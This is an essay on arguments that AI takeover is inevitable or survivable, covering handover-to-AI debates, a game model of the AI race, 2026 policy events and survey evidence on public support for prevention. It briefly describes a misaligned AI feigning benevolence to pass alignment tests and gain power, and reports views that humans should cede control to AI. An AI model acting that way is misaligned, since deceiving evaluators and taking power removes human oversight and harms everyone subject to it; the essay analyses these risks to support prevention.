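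Some people think an AI takeover would be good, or at least acceptable. Davis compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then has nothing left to do. She writes that being a bootloader isn't necessarily bad, and gives the immigrants who came to Ellis Island as an example of people who played that role for others. Teslo has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, though she doesn't think the view is common.

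Davis took the bootloader comparison from Musk, whose attitude to it has changed. In August 2014 Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and thought it unfortunate that this was increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without expressing hope or regret. By this autumn he was calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for a bootloader, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he was still concerned about safety. On 1 December, in an interview with *Tablet* magazine that appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that he was still on humanity's side and that ideally a superintelligence would guard people. His forecast has hardly changed in twelve years, so the changes in his attitude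 are not evidence of whether it is right.

The best argument for welcoming a successor is that intelligence and experience matter wherever they occur, which makes a preference for humans look like prejudice. Musk said in the same interview that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for holding that preference. Parents also accept that their children will replace them and live differently.

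But parents choose to have children, and they usually get to know them. People also don't lose their claim to go on living because something more intelligent could use the space. Even if both objections fail, the case for succession depends on the successor being worth having. A misaligned AI might fill the galaxies with paperclips, which wouldn't fulfil anyone's idea of a cosmic purpose, so supporters of succession should want to prevent most takeovers.

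A ten-year delay would also deprive the successors of only a few billionths of the resources within their reach, at the rate Greenblatt estimated for an expanding AI.

### Handing over control on purpose

In *AI*, a newsletter essay on "handoverism", Parekh (2026) describes a handover to AI as something people would do gently and by choice, unlike a takeover.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has defended the idea. He describes several versions, and Parekh names five: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo reads Alexander as preferring "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's.

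This approval is conditional, and it doesn't predict that anyone will meet the condition. Teslo asks how anyone could, since a misaligned AI that wanted power would have good reason to seem benevolent until it got it. Suppose half of all candidate AIs are misaligned, and a test passes 99% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About one in eleven of the AIs that pass would be misaligned. If the bad ones were clever enough to pass half the time, it would be about one in three. People who handed control to one of those would have carried out the takeover for it, and could not take the power back.

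It is unclear how many people favour handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, and more inside the companies. That estimate is one newcomer's impression, though Ball also calls the view extraordinarily common in AI safety circles in Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Mills also reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

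The comparison works for driving because a city that regrets letting the cars in can ban them again. Handing over the power to make and repeal such rules would be permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar distinction in response to the report. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said the reporting had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that finishes a task from beginning to end. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the month.

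Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, doubts that the executives who reject handover have an alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he writes that the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, people who say that superintelligence is coming and that humans must stay in control are promising something nobody knows how to deliver. That is a reason to stop trying to build superintelligence, and only someone who already thinks stopping is impossible would take it as a reason for resignation.

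People could also lose control without AI seizing it or anyone deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run them will have become too complicated. Each step toward that point would be a sensible use of a better tool, and no single step would seem like the time to object.

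### Advice that sounds like a forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a widely read disaster scenario the year before, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

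*AI 2040* depends on the belief that present decisions matter, though a reader could easily mistake it for an inevitability claim because it accepts that someone will build superintelligence. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, he wants to use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread AI's benefits and avoid giving a few people unprecedented power. Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover, so the document can advise delay and still expect people to give up control when the delay ends. Alexander introduced the plan warmly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which makes him a supporter of both handover and delay.

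Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 proposal to build something like maternal instincts into AI is advice too. He cited a mother and her baby as a case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But a baby controls its mother only by getting her to care for it. It doesn't decide where the family lives, and unlike a baby, humanity wouldn't grow up and take charge. So Hinton's plan might keep people safe while leaving them disempowered, though it still assumes that developers can affect what happens.

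| Who | Will someone build superintelligence? | Will humans lose control? | Does it matter what people do now? | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslo's laboratory employee | Yes, and nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes, since some AI rulers are far better than others | Resignation |
| Davis | Yes | Yes | Probably not enough to ensure a good result | Prediction, with some approval |
| Musk | Increasingly likely | Probably | Yes | Prediction, lately with approval |
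| Alexander | The argument doesn't depend on it | He would choose it if the AI were fully aligned | Yes | Conditional approval |
| *AI 2040* | Yes, but people can delay it by ten years | By handover, on Teslo's reading | Yes | Advice |
| Hinton | He expects it | AI will seek control | Yes, if developers can make it care | Advice |

Only Davis comes close to making all three claims.

### Why competition is the best argument

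The best argument for inevitability is that companies and countries won't stop developing AI when they can't trust each other to stop. Ben Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, writes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026) that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they couldn't stop anyway because of the race with China. Teslo has met people in the industry who want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

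Attempts to make the AI race safer have tended to add competitors. Musk has said that he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, whose attitude to AI safety alarmed him. When he thought OpenAI had drifted from its mission, he founded xAI. Buterin sees the same logic in a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which the most careful companies go as fast as they can, gain a lead and use it to work on safety. Buterin argues that this is in practice the same as what the most nationalistic advocates of racing propose, because both assume that the good side must get there first.

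A small model shows how such a race can trap people who would all rather avoid it. Two developers, A and B, each choose to race or to wait. The chance of takeover is 20% if both race, 16% if only one does, and 5% if both wait. Each developer would lose 100 points in a takeover, so a 20% chance is an expected loss of 20 points. A developer who races alone also gains 10 points from the lead, and the other loses 10.

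| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A −5, B −5 | A −26, B −6 |
| A races | A −6, B −26 | A −20, B −20 |

If A expects B to race, A does better to race as well, since −20 is better than −26. If A is certain that B will wait, A does better to wait, since −5 is better than −6. So whether both race or both wait, neither gains by switching alone, although both racing is four times as bad for each of them as both waiting. A should wait only if it is more than about 86% sure that B will too.

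If the lead is worth 12 points instead of 10, a lone racer scores −4, and racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say the race is unstoppable usually have it in mind. Whether the real race has this form depends on how its leaders weigh winning against the risk to themselves. Someone who believes takeover is likely and deadly has little reason to value the lead so highly.

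Waiting gets harder as the number of developers grows. If ten rivals each had an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement to wait, the chance that all ten would keep it is only about 60%. Cheaper computing increases the number of possible rivals over time, so this argument is stronger against a permanent halt than against a delay.

However, a rule that penalizes racing by more than 6 points makes waiting the better option in either version of the model, whatever the other side does. A government can impose such a penalty on companies. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so an agreement between them would need inspections and threats that both sides believe. That is difficult, but negotiators can work on it.

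### Finite pressures and temporary delays

Katja Grace, who wrote about trading with ants, thinks much reasoning about AI risk shows a bad mental habit, "where any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". People with this habit reason that a regulation that won't stop every dangerous project is worthless, that any economic incentive to build AI will beat any incentive against it, and that a delay that can't last forever won't last at all. She called this a weak guess about a bias, but the model supports her point, since the pull towards racing was worth 6 points and a penalty of 7 was enough to overcome it.

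People have slowed down valuable technologies before. Public opposition held back nuclear power and genetically modified crops in many countries, even though both were profitable elsewhere. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, after the United States and the Soviet Union had thought for decades that it was too dangerous to stop building them. These cases show that people can resist strong incentives to build a technology, but they don't match AI exactly. Countries cut their arsenals after building them, and nobody may get that chance with a misaligned superintelligence. AI also has more money behind it than genetically modified crops ever did, and more of the economy now depends on it.

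Delaying an AI takeover has value even if the takeover is inevitable. If a takeover in 2030 would kill everyone, putting it off until 2040 would give each person alive today up to ten more years. A delay can also lower the chance of takeover if researchers use the time to learn how to give AIs good goals and governments use it to develop ways to check what companies do.

Delay also has downsides, especially for people who are old or ill, and it can be wasted. If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones catch up. If everyone keeps buying chips during a pause, progress may be faster and harder to control afterward. These are good reasons for a delay to cover all the main developers and their hardware, but they don't make delay impossible.

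### What happened in 2026

Several events this year made a halt look less likely. By late October, five of the largest American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, most of it connected with AI, by Bloomberg's count. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that they and President Trump described as "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, pointed out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on the next model.

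The money already committed to AI gives investors a strong interest in continuing. Their spending is evidence of what they expect, but it doesn't bind governments. Data centres can also run weaker AI systems, so a limit on superintelligence wouldn't make most of the spending worthless.

Another event showed that people can still hold AI back. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision slowed the company by weeks, as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But it is direct evidence against the idea that a company in a race can never hold back a finished product.

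California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. None of these laws bans superintelligence, but they show that legislatures can pass rules for the leading companies while the race goes on. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek such an agreement when it chairs the G20 next year. This is much less than a treaty, but a government that thought losing control was unavoidable would have little reason to make the call.

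The most ambiguous evidence came from inside the laboratories. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their strongest internal models can ever be released safely. According to Castro, the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. The employees' doubts support the claim that humans will lose control if companies keep building stronger systems with present methods. But some of those employees think training should stop, which counts against the claim that everyone will go on regardless. Leaving a model unreleased doesn't settle the matter, because a company can still use it internally to build the next one. Amodei said that this kind of self-improvement might need limits, and that deployment for it may have to slow or stop.

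Ball argues that someone who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago, if told what today's AI can do, would have predicted much more unemployment and human disempowerment than there is. This is a fair point against people who expect every gain in AI ability to take power from humans at once. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people stay in charge of work that machines can do most of but not all of, and a superintelligence could do all of it. Ball admits that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

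### How the belief could make itself true

In the two-developer model, both racing and waiting are possible outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will wait. A would wait only if it put that chance at 86% or more, so it races. B sees this and races too. Both conclude that the race was unstoppable, even though their expectation of a race is what caused it.

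People building AI who believe somebody else will do it anyway lose both their sense of responsibility and their reason to stop. The employee who spoke to Teslo sounded resigned, as though someone else had already settled the question. An engineer who thinks the outcome is fixed may see a job at a laboratory as harmless, even though each capable person who joins brings the outcome nearer.

Officials who accept the claim will put their effort into adapting to AI and little into the inspections and agreements that could slow it down. Without those, no country can check what its rivals are doing, which gives all of them another reason to race. Voters who accept the claim have no reason to reward a politician who tries to slow AI down.

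In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he also called the passage through powerful AI itself "inevitable". The two statements are consistent, since people could survive powerful AI even if its arrival is certain. But telling rivals and governments that it is certain to arrive gives them a reason to hurry. James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that the industry's "prophets" push a story in which godlike AI is certain to come and only they can keep people safe from it. Whatever their motives, companies gain from a belief that makes limits look pointless and their own leadership look necessary.

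A self-fulfilling belief can be true, and rejecting it isn't enough to escape it. If only A becomes optimistic and waits while B races, A gets the worst result in the table. Measures such as inspections, penalties or a law that binds every domestic competitor at once help by giving each side good reason to expect the other to wait.

The claim may also provoke people instead of discouraging them. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to machines, because they fear it feeds a public backlash. That same week Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Surveys and experiments can measure how many voters react as Moore did and how many give up.

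## What surveys and experiments show about support for prevention

People who object to survival claims usually fear that listeners will worry less about AI and so be less willing to support prevention. The fear about inevitability claims is that listeners will stay worried but decide that acting is pointless. Either claim could instead increase support for prevention. Someone who hears that AI will keep humans as pets might find the idea degrading and want to stop it, and someone who hears that nobody can stop a takeover might respond with defiance, as Governor Moore did.

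No published experiment appears to have tested either hypothesis directly. Researchers have shown people messages about AI and jobs, energy use, or extinction, but not a message that a superintelligence would keep humans as pets, leave them a reserve or trade with them. Nobody appears to have told a randomly chosen group that an AI takeover is inevitable and then measured their support for prevention. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from online surveys of Americans.

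### Public opinion as a starting point

In early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. The centre surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, and 17% expected it to have a positive effect.

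The survey gives a rough idea of how much reassurance could change these views. Among people who expected AI's effects to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected very positive effects. So even a message that turned the most pessimistic people into the most optimistic would leave a large minority wanting more regulation. The 40-point gap probably overstates the effect of changing people's minds, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as which party they support.

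The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes closer to the subject of takeover. In its poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and few people will tell a pollster that they want uncontrollable AI, so the 64% may include many who would not accept much inconvenience for such limits.

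About half of the respondents in the same poll expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. Since 64% wanted a halt, at least about 14% of respondents wanted one but didn't expect to get it. This is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring belief in inevitability. But people can expect a bad outcome without thinking that nobody can prevent it, and many campaign for causes they expect to lose.

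Pollsters ask about control of AI less often than about its regulation. Around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 10,000 people in five Western countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many people were therefore concerned about AI, but few treated it as a priority, so messages could affect how much people do about it even without changing their opinions.

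Support for safety extends beyond the United States. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and Brazil, to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The regulations varied at random in their purpose, who would enforce them and whether they were national or international. People chose a regulation that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first, though in China the difference was too small to rule out chance.

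People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. Claims that superintelligent AI would keep humans around might weaken that preference if they make AI seem less risky. The finding is only a correlation, though, and a general distrust of technology companies could lead people to hold both views.

Some reports that the public is calm about AI rely on old data. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, March 2026) describes a study in which most of the 402 participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world", but they had answered in June 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release. By contrast, the Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports that 36% of American voters call AI "a big threat" and another 35% call it "concerning".

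### Reassuring people about AI

The experiments closest to the first hypothesis test the effects of good news about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 American adults into groups. Some read that AI could greatly reduce energy use and emissions in buildings, others read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read neither text. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42.

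The good news lowered support by 4.2 points. The paper's summary describes this as a real fall, but the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, since chance alone would produce a fall that large about 7% of the time. When the text cited a news article instead of a scientific study, support fell by 6.0 points, which was statistically significant. The bad news raised support by 5.4 points, which was also significant.

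The good news improved people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the bad news worsened it by 29.4. Support for regulation, measured on a scale of the same length, moved only about a fifth as much in both cases. If that ratio held for AI takeover, a claim that humans would survive would have to reduce people's fear a lot to lower support for prevention even slightly. The ratio could easily be different for a danger that threatens people's lives.

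People who read the bad news also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on humanity, while the good news had no clear effect on that question. Brodeur and colleagues suggest one reason is that the good news was about buildings and the bad news was about AI more broadly. A claim that superintelligent AI would keep humans around is broader than news about buildings, so its effect may not be as weak.

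A larger experiment measured what people were willing to do as well as what they thought. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a fictional politician's statement about automation, AI and jobs. The politician forecast new jobs and higher productivity in the optimistic version, and fewer and worse jobs in the pessimistic version. The balanced version combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements.

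Among respondents who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered these shares by 2.6 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively. Most of the lost signatures would have gone to the pessimistic petition. Optimism about AI therefore slightly weakened both people's desire for protection and their willingness to ask for it, as the first hypothesis predicts.

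The balanced statement increased demand for intervention by 4.0 points but lowered willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points. A poll with only policy questions would have missed the drop in willingness to sign. But the lost signatures came mainly from the optimistic petition, so the statement did not discourage people who wanted limits on AI. The pessimistic statement did not discourage them either. It raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points and had no clear effect on signing.

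When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, and this news may have overshadowed a paragraph from a fictional politician. The effect of a single survival claim in a news article is probably short-lived too. Hearing the same claim for years from famous technologists could have a larger effect, but a one-off experiment can't measure that.

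These optimistic messages describe a future in which people benefit from AI while still running their countries. A survival claim, that people will lose control but stay alive, may well reassure people less.

### Calming fears of a takeover

In the research on AI messages, the closest thing to a claim that AI would keep humans around is the statement that AI isn't conscious. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how wording affects public understanding, tested this statement with people, some of whom had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over" human societies. It told them that AI is a computer program that finds patterns in data and is not aware as humans are. According to its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the statement seemed to reassure them, and the conversation moved away from the subject.

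The FrameWorks Institute's toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends distinguishing AI from human intelligence because doing so "reduces fatalism and fear". The institute considers this a benefit because it wants people to think about biased data and regulation instead.

The statement may be true, but it gives little reason to stop worrying about a takeover. An AI that makes paperclips could seize the zinc it needs without being conscious. Participants apparently became calmer after hearing something that had little to do with the danger, and a survival claim could have the same effect on people who don't consider what it leaves out.

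The focus groups are weak evidence about how common the reaction is. They had only 36 participants and took place in August 2023, according to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI Methods Supplement* (2026). One confident person can also change the direction of a group discussion.

The statement also led participants to describe AI as a technology that humans can control, which might make them more willing to demand rules for it. That sense of control could keep support for prevention steady, or even raise it, despite the loss of some fear. A claim that humans would survive under a kind AI ruler would also remove some fear, but it would probably not give people a sense of control.

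### Frightening people about AI

Experiments show how much warnings change people's views on catastrophic risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

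The headlines about existential threats increased participants' belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In one experiment, participants who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a borderline significant result. The drop disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. Concern about one danger did not reduce concern about the other, so there is little reason to expect worry about job losses to make people ignore a takeover.

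Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition and support for AI policies, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their finding about individuals does not show how warnings affect funding or regulators' attention.

Survival claims usually appear as replies to warnings, and a small poll by the research group AI Impacts comes closest to that situation. The group asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them an argument for worrying, and asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the first round, when counterarguments appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this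 uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries.

The group then removed the counterarguments and polled 500 people. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument for worry had made people less worried when it came with objections, and it made them only slightly more worried without them. This suggests that a survival claim could cancel the effect of a warning, even if people found the warning fairly convincing.

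AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and many of the changes may be noise. Participants found a control consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production about as compelling as the real arguments. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

Its question also combined extinction with disempowerment. The claim that humans would survive concerns only extinction, so a participant who believed it and reasoned carefully might move some probability from extinction to disempowerment and give the same answer. A lower estimate would suggest that the participant had mistaken survival for safety, but nobody has used the question to test this.

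Campaigners have drawn stronger conclusions from research on which warnings work best. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn at random from 18 and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk ranked last of the six themes.

The method ranks messages against each other, without a control group that saw no message. It can therefore show that other messages appealed more than warnings about extinction, but not whether those warnings have a small effect, no effect or a harmful one. It also relies on people's own reports of what would influence them, which may be wrong.

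Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction warnings fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their existing worldview. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known findings in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. This doesn't refute the whole theory, which has a large literature behind it, but it makes the theory a poor basis for claiming that people can't bear to hear about extinction, or that they would engage more with a story in which an AI keeps them alive.

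### Telling people when it will happen

A forecast with a date can make an outcome sound inevitable. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. They gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining.

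People who saw any of the three forecast dates were more worried on average than the control group, but their policy views did not change. Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on worry by itself. The researchers thought people might have found it more credible than a forecast of imminent upheaval, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

This is evidence that hearing "AI is coming soon" is not enough to make people either demand action or give up on it. It is only weak evidence about the effect of being told that action is useless, because the forecasts did not mention whether anyone could prevent the job losses. Retraining and a basic income also help people cope with automation, so someone who considered automation unstoppable would have more reason to support them.

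The table shows how these experiments changed support for policy and willingness to act. None of the messages concerned an AI takeover.

| Experiment | Message | Support for policy | Willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI will save energy | −4.2 on a 200-point scale, not quite significant | Not measured |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI will use a lot of energy | +5.4 on a 200-point scale | Not measured |
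| Battiston and colleagues | AI will be good for jobs | −2.6 percentage points | −3.0 percentage points |
| Battiston and colleagues | AI may be good or bad for jobs | +4.0 percentage points | −3.5 percentage points, mostly from the pro-AI petition |
| Battiston and colleagues | AI will be bad for jobs | +6.7 percentage points | No clear change |
| Menon and Zhang | AI will replace workers by a given year | No clear change | Not measured |

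### Getting used to what seems certain

Older research in psychology bears on the inevitability claim, although it concerns elections, laws, health and the climate. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost varied how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed to win, just before the American presidential election of 2000. The more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the more desirable Democrats and Republicans found it, including those who supported the other candidate. People without a party did not show this pattern.

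Applied to AI, the finding suggests that people who come to think a takeover is likely may also begin to think it wouldn't be so bad. The two messages would then reinforce each other, because people who expect to lose control have a motive to believe that AI would treat them well. This could also partly explain why Musk now expresses approval of an outcome he once hoped to avoid, though many other things could too.

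But a voter who comes to accept a president they opposed expects another election in four years. Kay, Jimenez and Jost did not test whether people can rationalise a permanent loss or their own deaths. People can also come to like an outcome a little more and still try to prevent it, as supporters of a candidate who is behind in the polls often do when they keep campaigning.

People may be more likely to accept a restriction when it is certain to take effect. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, compared responses to restrictions on personal freedom, such as lower speed limits. When a restriction was certain to take effect, people viewed it more favourably than a control group did. When there was a small chance that it would not take effect, they viewed it less favourably and valued the threatened freedom more, a response psychologists call reactance.

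If the same holds for AI, the claims "nobody can stop a takeover" and "a takeover is very likely unless people act" would have opposite effects, even though they imply nearly the same likelihood of a takeover. The second claim implies that people could still prevent it, which gives them something to defend. This prediction comes from two experiments about modest rules that governments had the authority to make. People might not grant a misaligned AI the same authority, however certain its victory seemed.

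A later set of field studies suggests that people are less likely to accept a distant takeover quickly. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared people's attitudes in the days before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans thought better of a ban on plastic water bottles once it began, and Americans thought better of Trump's presidency after his inauguration. Although people had known about these changes for weeks or months, their attitudes shifted mainly when the changes took effect. People might therefore do little to rationalise a takeover forecast for 2035 now, and much more once it had happened and was too late to prevent.

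Research on frightening health messages bears on the other half of the hypothesis, the sense that action is worthwhile, which psychologists call efficacy. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they also told people what they could do, and the review found no circumstances in which they backfired.

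Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Threatening Communication*. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it (efficacy), and found that threats changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two reviews disagree about whether fear achieves anything by itself, but both imply that warnings are less effective when people think they can't do anything. A speaker who describes the horrors of a takeover and says it is unstoppable should therefore expect less action than one who only describes the horrors.

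One person can quit smoking or have a child vaccinated, but nobody can prevent an AI takeover alone. The relevant belief is therefore collective efficacy, the belief that a group such as a country can succeed. Climate change is a better comparison than smoking or vaccination because limiting it also requires many people and governments to act together.

In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Marlon and colleagues distinguished the reasons Americans gave for hope or doubt about the climate. Some people hoped that God or nature would solve the problem without human effort, which the researchers called false hope. Others believed that humans could not affect the outcome, which they called fatalistic doubt. Both groups tended to be less supportive of climate policy and less politically active. False hope resembles trusting a superintelligence to be kind, and fatalistic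 doubt resembles thinking a takeover is unavoidable.

The study can't show that the beliefs caused the inactivity. People who dislike climate policy for other reasons may adopt whichever belief excuses them from supporting it, and people who profit from AI or enjoy using it could do the same.

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, tested the effect of an optimistic message about progress in reducing carbon emissions in an experiment. It made people feel less at risk and less distressed than a pessimistic message did, which weakened their motivation to reduce emissions. This is some of the best support for the first hypothesis from outside AI, since a survival claim is also good news about a danger that remains.

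However, the effects of climate messages are usually small and depend on what researchers measure. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions raised people's willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The largest increase in support for policy was only 2.6%. None of the 11 interventions increased the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. An experiment that measures only opinions about AI could therefore miss the effect that matters most to people working on prevention.

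### A trial that would test both claims

A randomised trial could settle much of this at modest cost. All participants would first read the same short, neutral explanation of how an AI takeover might happen. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups.

| | No inevitability claim | Inevitability claim |
|---|---|---|
| No survival claim | Explanation only | Explanation, then "nobody can prevent this" |
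| Survival claim | Explanation, then "the AI would keep humans alive" | Explanation, then both claims |

In this design, each participant helps test both hypotheses. Researchers find the effect of the survival claim by comparing the two lower groups with the two upper ones, and the effect of the inevitability claim by comparing the right-hand groups with the left-hand ones. People who read a survival claim would see one of three versions, about pets, a reserve or trade, so that the result would not depend on one image.

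The questions have to separate outcomes that P(doom) combines. Participants would estimate the chance of an AI takeover and the chance that humans would die out if it happened, then rate how bad it would be to live under an AI's permanent control. The claim that humans would survive a takeover gives people a reason to lower the second estimate. Participants who also lowered the first would have misunderstood the claim.

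Researchers could reuse some wording from existing surveys. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks whether people agree that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The FrameWorks Institute has tested questions about collective efficacy, including whether it is realistic to think that "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". Researchers could replace bias with the danger of a takeover. They should also ask about specific policies with obvious disadvantages, such as a ten-year delay to new medical treatments, because nearly everyone supports safety when it requires no sacrifice.

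The trial should measure action as well as opinion. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, 45% of the control group were willing to sign a petition, but only about 3% of participants signed one on the petition website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the messages people had read. A simpler method would be to pay each participant a bonus of a few dollars and let them give some of it to a group that works on prevention. The researchers would know how much each person gave after each message.

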